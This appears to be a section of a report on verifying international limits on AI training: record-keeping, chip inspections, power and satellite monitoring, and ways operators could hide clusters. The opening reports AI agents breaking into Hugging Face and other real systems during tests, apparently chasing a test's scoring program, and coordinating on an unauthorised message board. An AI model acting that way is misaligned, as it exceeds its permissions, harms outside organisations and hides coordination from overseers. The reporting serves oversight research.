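### What the logs of 2026 revealed

In 2026, outsiders reconstructed past AI activity from records, though the activity was an attack by AI agents, not a training run. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

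On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR's explanation was that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked.

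The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can write a detailed account of an event from records six weeks later. It is weaker evidence that a re-audit would work on a hostile operator, because OpenAI cooperated, the records had survived, and the victim had already reported a problem, so METR knew what to look for.

Other incidents took longer to come out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package that one of the models made had run on 15 systems. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government sites during the summer, the Associated Press reported, and the company learned of access to Medicare only weeks after it happened. Both companies had full access to their own systems and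 every reason to want to know. An outside auditor with a complete set of logs could just as easily miss a short episode unless something directs attention to it.

### How long developers must keep records

The law requires much less than a re-audit would need. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to keep their model documentation, including old versions, for ten years after a model goes on the market. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, sets the same ten-year minimum for records of model evaluations and safety measures.

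Ten years would be long enough for most re-audits, but the documentation only describes the model and its training. It includes the amount of compute and the kinds of data the developer used, but not the checkpoints and ordered data a verifier would need to repeat any of the work. The ten years also start when the model goes on the market, so the period may never start for a cancelled run and has not yet started for a paused one.

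California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports. Developers may remove trade secrets and other sensitive passages, but must keep the removed text in full for five years. An auditor could use that text to see what a company had withheld from the public about a model, but the rule does not require the company to keep a training transcript.

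New York's legislature went further in 2025. The first version of its RAISE Act required developers to keep safety test results, though not records of the training run, for as long as a model was in use and five years after that. The results had to be detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Lawmakers then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

### When no records exist

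A verifier can still set an upper limit on the computation in a past run if it knows how many chips a site had and for how long. The 10,000 chips in the example could not have done more than 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, even at peak speed. A site with 300 such chips could not have reached 10^24 in that time. Such a limit can rule out a large run at a small site, but at a large site it shows only what the operator could have done.

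If the weights survive, the verifier can test what the model is able to do, which may be enough if the agreement limits dangerous abilities. A model's abilities are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less. The memory test of Choi and colleagues would also lose much of its value if only the final weights survived. It relies on a model fitting recent training data unusually well, an effect that fades as training continues, so it needs the earlier checkpoints. Inspectors could also interview former staff, who may remember what the weights do not show.

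Missing transcripts could also count as a violation, like missing data behind a network tap. Shavit compares an audit of training with a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues would let governments treat such a refusal as a breach of procedure. This is fair only if the developer was already required to keep transcripts when the run began. None of the European, Californian or New York rules required a full transcript of the runs that ended in 2026, so a developer's having since deleted one is not grounds to presume a violation.

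## What inspectors can establish on site

Even complete records can describe hardware that is no longer there, so inspectors have to check it in person. Suppose they return to a site the size of xAI's in Memphis a year after carrying out a closing inspection at the end of its training run. The operator says the site's 200,000 chips are now used to serve customers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department or an accredited auditor could inspect American chips abroad. Before the visit, the company would hand over an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald rate such inspections as highly effective but too costly to be routine. Because the inspections are meant to catch smuggling,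 they cover where the chips are but not what they compute.

An up-to-date inventory may not exist. The Commerce Department's records show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are at a given site today. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a confidential hardware inventory report, modelled on the lists of material that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. It would cover processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips. Krawec considers this unlikely for now because no international body has the power to demand such a report. The nuclear lists also include changes since the previous report, which a returning inspector would need most.

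### Walking through the building

IAEA inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, starting during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. On a return visit, inspectors would compare the site with the plans from the closing inspection and look for new walls, cable ducts, cooling pipes and transformers.

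Inspectors can also use the plans to set an upper limit on the site's past computing, since a building with power and cooling for 20,000 chips cannot have run 200,000 at full speed. New cooling equipment in an emptied hall would be an early sign of a restart, because the operator has to install it before the chips can run. If the chips never left, a restart needs no building work, so inspectors could not detect it by walking through the site.

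A data centre that was finished before any agreement existed is harder to check, because the operator could have left a secret room off the plans. Such a room would still need power, and two thousand chips at 700 watts each draw 1.4 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors can look for it by tracing the power lines and water pipes from where they enter the building to where they end.

### Counting chips

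Nobody has to check all 200,000 serial numbers. Inspectors can pick chips at random from the inventory, go to the racks and see whether the right ones are there. The arithmetic is the same as in Shavit's audit: if a fraction f of the chips is missing or substituted, n checks all miss the problem with probability of about (1 − f)^n. To bring that down to 5%, inspectors need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

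For a discrepancy of 1%, this comes to 299 checks, whether the site has 200,000 chips or two million. A small site needs slightly fewer, because inspectors do not check the same chip twice. If ten of 1,000 chips are missing, about 260 checks are enough.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 200,000 | Checks for 95% confidence | Time those chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 29 | 35 hours |
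| 1% | 2,000 | 299 | Two weeks |
| 0.1% | 200 | About 3,000 | Five months |
| 0.008% | 16 | About 34,000 | Five years |

The last column uses the chip speed assumed earlier and the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. If an agreement banned only runs on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, 300 checks would be plenty, because the missing 2,000 chips would be far too few for such a run. Under the stricter ban of Scher and colleagues, those chips could complete a forbidden run in two weeks. If a check takes ten minutes, six inspectors can do 300 checks in about a day, but 34,000 checks would take them more than five months.

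Inspectors' chance of noticing missing chips also depends on how many different servers they open. AI chips usually come eight to a server, and an operator that wants to move some will probably take whole servers. If 1% of the servers are gone, inspectors who open 38 servers and read every serial number will have checked 304 chips but have only a 32% chance of noticing. To be confident of noticing, they need to open about 300 different servers.

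By checking chips against the operator's inventory, inspectors can detect listed chips that have left the site, but not extra chips that the operator never listed. Unlisted chips matter more for a restart at the site itself, so inspectors should also pick places in the building at random and check that any chips they find there are on the inventory.

Some mismatches will have an innocent explanation, because chips fail and operators replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example site would replace 900 chips between the two visits, and a sample of 300 would include one or two of the replacements. Chips may wear out faster in a frontier cluster, so a higher replacement rate would not prove cheating. Inspectors could ask the operator to keep the failed chips and show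 them.

If inspectors find every chip from the old project on site, that is good evidence that none of them is training a model somewhere else on the day of the visit. The count doesn't show what the chips computed during the year, or whether the operator took some away for six months and brought them back.

### The dummy servers of 2025

The formula holds only if the sample is random and inspectors recognise substitutes. The sample is random only if the operator cannot predict it and has no time to fill the gaps after learning what was chosen. Inspectors must also stop anyone from moving counted chips to a rack that has yet to be inspected.

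It is harder to guarantee that inspectors will recognise a fake when they check one. If a fraction f of the items are fake and inspectors recognise each fake with probability d, the chance that n checks all miss is (1 − fd)^n. Inspectors who recognise only half the fakes need about 600 checks instead of 300, and if they can't recognise any, no number of checks is enough.

A brief search found no published account of an inspection exercise or pilot at a data centre in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest recent examples are two inspections of AI servers at warehouses in Southeast Asia, both in an American smuggling case. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that a company in the region bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer and secretly sent many of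 them to China. The defendants allegedly displayed thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff.

In August 2025, compliance staff from the manufacturer, Super Micro, counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the staff were looking at dummies and the real servers were already gone. If so, nearly everything they counted was fake, so a single check that could tell a real server from a replica would probably have exposed the scheme.

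On the eve of a Commerce Department inspection in December, a broker named Willy Sun and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto dummy servers. Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant. He has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large. It is unclear from the published allegations whether the dummy servers deceived the inspectors.

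Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the people they meet against the credentials submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors can switch on a chip and have it sign a random number, as in a location check, because a replica has no key to sign with. They would have to cut the outside network connection first, or a replica could pass the number on to the real chip in another country.

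These tests are easier in a working data centre than in a warehouse, because a dummy in a running cluster gives off no heat and doesn't respond to messages. In storage, a sealed box containing a dummy looks the same as one containing real chips. Among ended projects, the risk of missing a dummy is therefore greatest where the operator says the chips are packed away in storage.

### Seals and cameras

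Inspectors need evidence of what happened between visits. The IAEA puts seals on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has a unique identifier and is designed to reveal any attempt to open the container. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites these seals as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. An intact seal on a crate of stored chips would be good evidence that nobody had used them since the last visit.

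A seal on an installed server has to go on a disconnected power or network cable, where nobody can reconnect the cable without breaking the seal. A seal on the cabinet door would stay intact even if training restarted, because chips can train a model without anyone opening the cabinet. Seals would not suit the example site, because its chips are serving customers and technicians have to open the cabinets for repairs.

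Cameras can monitor a working site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each one in view of another, so that anyone who blocks or opens a camera is filmed. Each camera would also hold a digital certificate in its hardware to prove that the footage came from that device. Footage could still be forged, because software can now generate convincing live video of an orderly server room. To counter this, they suggest giving unpredictable instructions during live inspections, such as asking staff to hold up a code, and using laser scanners that detect movement independently of the cameras.

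United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch stands where engineers tested missile engines. This worked because a camera can film a prohibited engine test. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a banned model, so cameras at a data centre can establish only that nobody has moved, swapped or rewired the equipment since the cameras were installed.

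Footage from the days before a visit may be more useful than footage of the visit. In the smuggling case, surveillance cameras had recorded the men preparing the dummies for the inspection. An inspector with a right to see the previous week's recordings could have seen those preparations.

### Cables, power and heat

Training depends on fast links between chips, so an agreement could require the operator to split the cluster into smaller groups when a project ends, with only slow connections between them. Returning inspectors would trace some of the cables and read the settings of the switches, the machines that direct traffic between chips. Under the same sampling rule, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a change to a tenth of the links, and restarting the old run would probably require restoring far more than that.

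The wiring is weak evidence of past training, because it shows how large a run the site could have supported, not whether one took place. It is also weak evidence about future training if only software keeps the groups apart, because an operator could restore the old settings soon after the inspectors left. Reconnecting thousands of missing cables would take much longer. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training across many smaller clusters, which would make a split less of an obstacle.

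Power and cooling logs cover the months between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends comparing a site's actual power draw with the expected draw of its declared chips, to find undeclared ones. At the example site, 2,000 hidden chips would add 1% to the 140 megawatts that the declared chips draw at full load. Extra cooling in a warm month could use as much power, so the logs might not reveal the hidden chips. Baker and colleagues say that fairly precise accounting may require a sensor for every chip, while one for each rack would be cheaper but less exact.

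Logs can also show roughly what kind of work the chips were doing. Power draw from serving customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a long training run draws power more steadily. If the load at the example site had stayed flat for a month, inspectors would have a reason to ask why, although the operator might have filled the quiet hours with other lawful jobs. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's would appear in the logs if the chips had stood idle, but not if they had switched to other work.

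Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a data centre inspection. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which makes doctoring harder because the power log has to agree with the cooling log, and both have to agree with the utility's bills. An operator who altered one log would have to alter the other to match, along with records held by the utility.

### Asking the people who worked there

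Even a perfect inspection of one site will not find a project that has moved to another. Before 1991, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied on routine checks of declared facilities. People who worked on an AI project may know where the weights went and who is still using them, which inspectors cannot learn from serial numbers.

Inspectors would interview engineers separately and ask each of them about the same events, such as when the run stopped, who ordered it to stop, where the last checkpoint is, and what the team worked on the following week. They would compare the answers with each other and with the logs. Interviews can uncover undocumented past activity or a current restart elsewhere, but they cannot establish that nothing has happened, because an honest engineer may not know about it.

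Baker and colleagues would limit interview questions to a narrow, agreed range so that they do not become a way to collect secrets. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, even though these would help, because governments could abuse them.

Interviewing staff after a project has ended is difficult because they take other jobs, move abroad and forget dates. The operator would have to give inspectors a list of the project's staff at the closing inspection, and release those staff from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from answering. But former employees may be more candid than current ones, since their old employer can no longer dismiss them.

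A whistleblower programme lets people report violations without being asked. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to the verifier, because employees can't know that a declaration is false if they have never read it. Regular meetings between verifiers and staff would make it harder for an employer to block reports. If everyone has to attend, nobody can tell from the meeting schedule who has reported something.

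Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money helped bring about a $415 million settlement and shared $83 million. The precedent shows that large rewards can bring out information about hidden conduct inside a company. But American law protected those three, whereas a government that was breaking an AI agreement might treat an engineer who reported the violation as a traitor.

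Large projects are harder to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With ten people, the chance would be just under 10%.

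Employees do not decide independently whether to report a violation, and a violator can choose staff for their loyalty and watch them. Resuming an old training run probably also takes fewer people than starting one, since the code and data are ready. Baker and colleagues expect automation to further reduce the number of people who know about such work. They mention that AI systems doing the engineering could be required to report violations, but an operator could train them not to.

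### Dangerous-capability work

Some research is dangerous even on a small scale. A dangerous-capability programme might adapt an existing model to design pathogens or break into computer networks, or look for a training method that produces such abilities with few resources. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

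Further training of a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 100 million tokens, that is 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one server with eight chips could complete in under four hours at the speed assumed earlier. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring only at more than 200 times that amount. The 16 H100-equivalents that they would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chip counts, cable checks and power logs would therefore do very little to detect such a programme. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, but these cover only large-scale computing.

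Inspectors would have to begin with the organisation. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of AI developers in which a team reviews code, checks that promised safeguards are in place and interviews key staff. For an ended programme, the most useful documents would be the original proposal, the approvals, the experiment logs, the budget and the staff list. Inspectors can learn from these what the researchers were trying to do, which they cannot learn from the hardware. Signs of a restart would include the same people working together again under another project's name, or new spending on the same data. The managed access rules would need particular care because the same files may hold trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon.

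The operator could keep the work out of the files or, as Wasil and colleagues warn, finish it in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. A small team also leaves few potential witnesses. Interviews with people who left when the programme closed may be more useful than another visit to the laboratory.

As a separate check, a verifier with access to the models could record a hash of every stored model at the closing inspection and compare the hashes when it returned. A changed hash would mean that somebody had altered the file, though not necessarily for a forbidden purpose. Testers could also try to get a model to show the prohibited ability. If they succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the model has it. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the operator might have trained the model to hide it or handed over a different model. Even a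 model that had lost the ability might regain it after a few more hours of training on a single server.

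## What can be detected from a distance

Nobody outside the building would notice a single server retraining a small model, because it draws only about as much electricity as ten homes. A large cluster is harder to hide because it needs a substation, rows of cooling units and thousands of expensive chips, all of which a foreign government can look for without asking permission.

Outsiders can watch a known former site for a restart, or search for a new site where the work has resumed. Watching is easier because they know the address and can compare each new image or reading with earlier ones. When searching, they have to find one building in a whole country, and its owner may have disguised it.

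### Watching a former site

Satellite photographs are most useful for recording construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they are much less useful for following a data centre's operation, because little changes outdoors once the building is finished. Cars in the car park show only that staff are probably at work.

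An operator restarting an emptied site would probably have to install cooling units and transformers outdoors, so photographs could reveal the restart, but not one at a site that had kept its chips.

Aerial and satellite images could show whether xAI was keeping to its limit on gas turbines in Memphis, because turbines are large and stand outdoors. The company had permission for 15, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, it began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

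Photographs can also contradict an operator's statements. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company, announced that the steel structures of its site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by its wording.

Infrared cameras record heat, so they could show that the chips at an idle site were running again. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists still lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research, and does not say how small a site the satellite could detect. Factories and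 power stations also give off heat, but at a known former site the operator's new, lawful work is the most likely source of confusion.

### Busy chips and forbidden training

Electricity data can show how heavily a site is being used. A verifier could get the data from the utility, from devices that measure activity on the grid, or through espionage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one megawatt of these servers can do about 8 × 10^23 operations in a month. If a former site full of H100s drew less than one megawatt over a month, it could not have completed a run that month at the level Scher and colleagues would ban.

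A high heat or power reading is much harder to interpret. Training a model and serving it to customers both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, often on the same chips, and both turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A warm roof or a 140-megawatt load therefore shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving one.

The daily rhythm of customer demand is another clue to what a site is doing. MIRI suggests that verifiers could sample a site's workloads for a while, learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with permitted work, and then monitor the site from outside. But it warns that indirect methods like this are hard to make robust against cheating. An operator could speed up a training run by day and slow it down at night to make its load look like customer traffic. Occasional satellite images could not record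 a daily pattern.

### Epoch AI's measurements

The best public evidence on remote measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of large AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the database covered 13 American sites at launch, with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

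According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. They then check satellite images for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Together these distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They also read building and air quality permits, which often give the number and size of the generators.

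The cooling equipment is the main visible evidence of how much power the computers can use:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives a rough chip count. This method works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

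At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit document implies about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates for both were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

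The test was generous because Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit the same reference figures. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI's own analysis is more optimistic, putting 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates for xAI's Memphis site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300.

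These comparisons use capacities from permits and company statements, not metered consumption. Analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower but can't see how fast they are turning, so a site built for 300 megawatts might be using 30.

The method also depends on recognising the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, but a government could copy the design for that purpose. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

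Even a good estimate of a site's size may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Images showed that Microsoft had paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, but they could not have confirmed OpenAI's pauses in training, which involved no building work.

### Searching for an undeclared site

Epoch AI's results are weak evidence about hidden sites, because its searches usually start from something already public. Epoch first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*, and it found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which relied on public data from 2019 to 2025, covered an estimated 10% to 20% of existing AI supercomputers.

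Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
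| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt limit rests largely on results from one image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the result does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

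The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful that analysts can find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Searching a country also produces false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 and a country had a million candidates, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

Electricity data can narrow the list of possible sites. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also draw steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A cluster of 100 H100s, which draws 0.1 megawatts, would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

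The size of cluster that 10 megawatts can support depends on the chips. At the ratio of power to computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, 10,000 H100-equivalents need 21 megawatts, which should be visible. At the ratio it projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, they need only 4.4 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a site just under the satellite limit could hold about ten times as much computing power as it could today.

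Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could also put the cluster underground, pump its heat into a large body of water or place it inside a power plant. Detecting the excavation might not be enough, since other underground construction looks similar. The site might not need the public grid either, because it could use a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A cluster could also be hidden on the seabed. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater data centres are to detect, and it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models.

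### Following the chips and the people

Sales records can show who bought a hidden cluster's chips, and customs records can show a surge in imports far beyond what a country's declared data centres need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But the owner is not always the user, and the chips may not be at the address on the invoice. A large order is also normal for a company building a lawful data centre.

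Smuggling shows how much these records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate.

Customs data are even less useful when an operator moves chips from a former training site to another building in the same country. A chip inventory taken at a closing inspection, combined with the location checks described earlier, would be better evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment, whose documents could reveal a site that chip records missed. Banks could flag unusually large payments for AI hardware, though a buyer could split the payments among shell companies.

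Intelligence agencies can recruit employees, intercept messages and break into computer networks. Their chance of success depends more on how many people know about a site than on how much power it uses, so success is less likely with smaller projects. An informant may know only that a site is guarded and secret, which is also true of a lawful military computing centre.

Security measures that help stop foreign agents from stealing weights would also make it harder for a foreign government to find out secretly whether a project had really ended. Lawfare discusses examples such as standards for access, staff screening and equipment at data centres with sensitive AI projects, and a US rule against Chinese equipment that the Trump administration shelved in early 2026.

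### How large a hidden cluster could be

Estimates of how large a cluster a government could hide vary widely. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that a state could feasibly hide clusters of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government was concealing them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They expect that researchers could trace many of the chips that Epoch AI did not, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which could be that large only if one owner held all the missing chips in one place.

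None of these is an estimate of how long a cluster could stay hidden. The time the cluster would need is easier to calculate, using the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match three months at Memphis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 50 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 months |

Remote detection therefore offers almost no protection for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but useful protection against a secret Memphis-sized run. That protection is weaker if the operator has kept a late checkpoint. If the operator cancelled a Memphis-sized run when it was 90% complete, 10,000 chips could finish it in six months, whereas the full run would take them five years.

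A larger cluster is easier to find but does not have to stay hidden as long. If a site with 10,000 chips faces a 20% chance of discovery each year, it has about a one in three chance of staying hidden for the five years it needs to match the Memphis run from scratch. A site with 100,000 chips needs only six months, so its annual risk of discovery would have to reach 89% before its chance of staying hidden fell that low. Nobody has published figures good enough to estimate the real risks.

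### Training spread over many small sites

An operator could avoid having a large site by using distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places work on separate parts of the data and periodically combine their results over the internet. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work at Google DeepMind that cut the network bandwidth this requires by a factor of about 100.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a weakness in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The draft forbids linking unregistered clusters for training, but an evader could hide thousands of chips in groups just below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If inspectors found one group, the evader could deny that it belonged to a network. A group of 16 H100s draws about 21 kilowatts, far too little for satellites or grid data to reveal.

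MIRI's analysis relies on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Actual runs have been much smaller. The developers of Covenant-72B trained the 72-billion-weight model using 20 copies that exchanged compressed updates, while the scheme MIRI describes would need tens of thousands of groups. According to the essay on chip regulation discussed earlier, the largest decentralised run was about 0.1% of frontier scale.

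MIRI's remedy is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces it to use five times as many groups of chips. Each group needs visits from technicians, any of whom might report it, and inspecting one group could reveal evidence of the others. If each of 20,000 groups had an independent one in 10,000 chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

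A network of medium-sized sites may be a more serious problem. Forty sites with 5,000 H100s each would match the number of chips at Memphis, and each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, less than satellites are known to detect. Forty is also much closer to the 20 copies used for Covenant-72B, although nobody has publicly shown that this training method works with so many chips at each site. An operator would still have to obtain 200,000 chips without leaving a trail, so supply records would probably be a better way to find the network than satellite images.

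### What remote evidence can do for a re-audit

Remote evidence is most useful for justifying a visit. New transformers at an emptied hall, a warm roof at a supposedly idle site or a steady load of ten megawatts with no known customer would each give inspectors a reason to visit. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections and to evaluate what governments tell it. Baker and colleagues expect images and open sources to work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

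Satellite imagery can also reduce the number of routine visits to emptied or idle sites. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, monthly images would cost $24,000 a year, less than a third of what the lowest-paid IAEA or OPCW inspectors earn. Clouds may block some images, and monthly images would miss a short burst of training at a site that still had its chips. An idle site would therefore also need continuous electricity data.

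For a few sites, remote checks could replace visits. If inspectors have confirmed that a building is empty and the utility has cut its high-voltage supply, images of the grounds and occasional infrared readings should reveal any attempt to refit it. A site that has switched from training to serving customers would still need visits, because training could restart there without showing up in any of these checks.

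## Hardware and reversibility compared with nuclear programmes

A former training site that now serves customers gives inspectors little evidence of what its chips used to compute. Nuclear inspectors usually have more evidence because they can weigh, sample and trace uranium and plutonium. The IAEA has examined past nuclear work in South Africa, Libya and Iran, in some cases many years after it stopped. How far this experience applies to AI depends on how much the IAEA's methods relied on records and access rather than on the material itself.

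### Chips and fissile material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on it because obtaining it is the hardest step in making a bomb. It is also rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between nuclear material and advanced AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot pick them up.

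| Point of comparison | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Enriched uranium or plutonium | AI chips |
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and enrichment | Number and type of chips |
| Balance | Uranium going into a plant must match what comes out and what stays inside | Declared work should match the chip-hours available |
| Traces | Particles that can last for many years | Files and logs, which the operator can delete |
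| Lawful uses | Power and research, mostly at low enrichment | Almost any heavy computing, on the same chips |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with access can copy the weights |
| Restart time | Often years if the material and equipment are gone | Days if the chips and a checkpoint remain |

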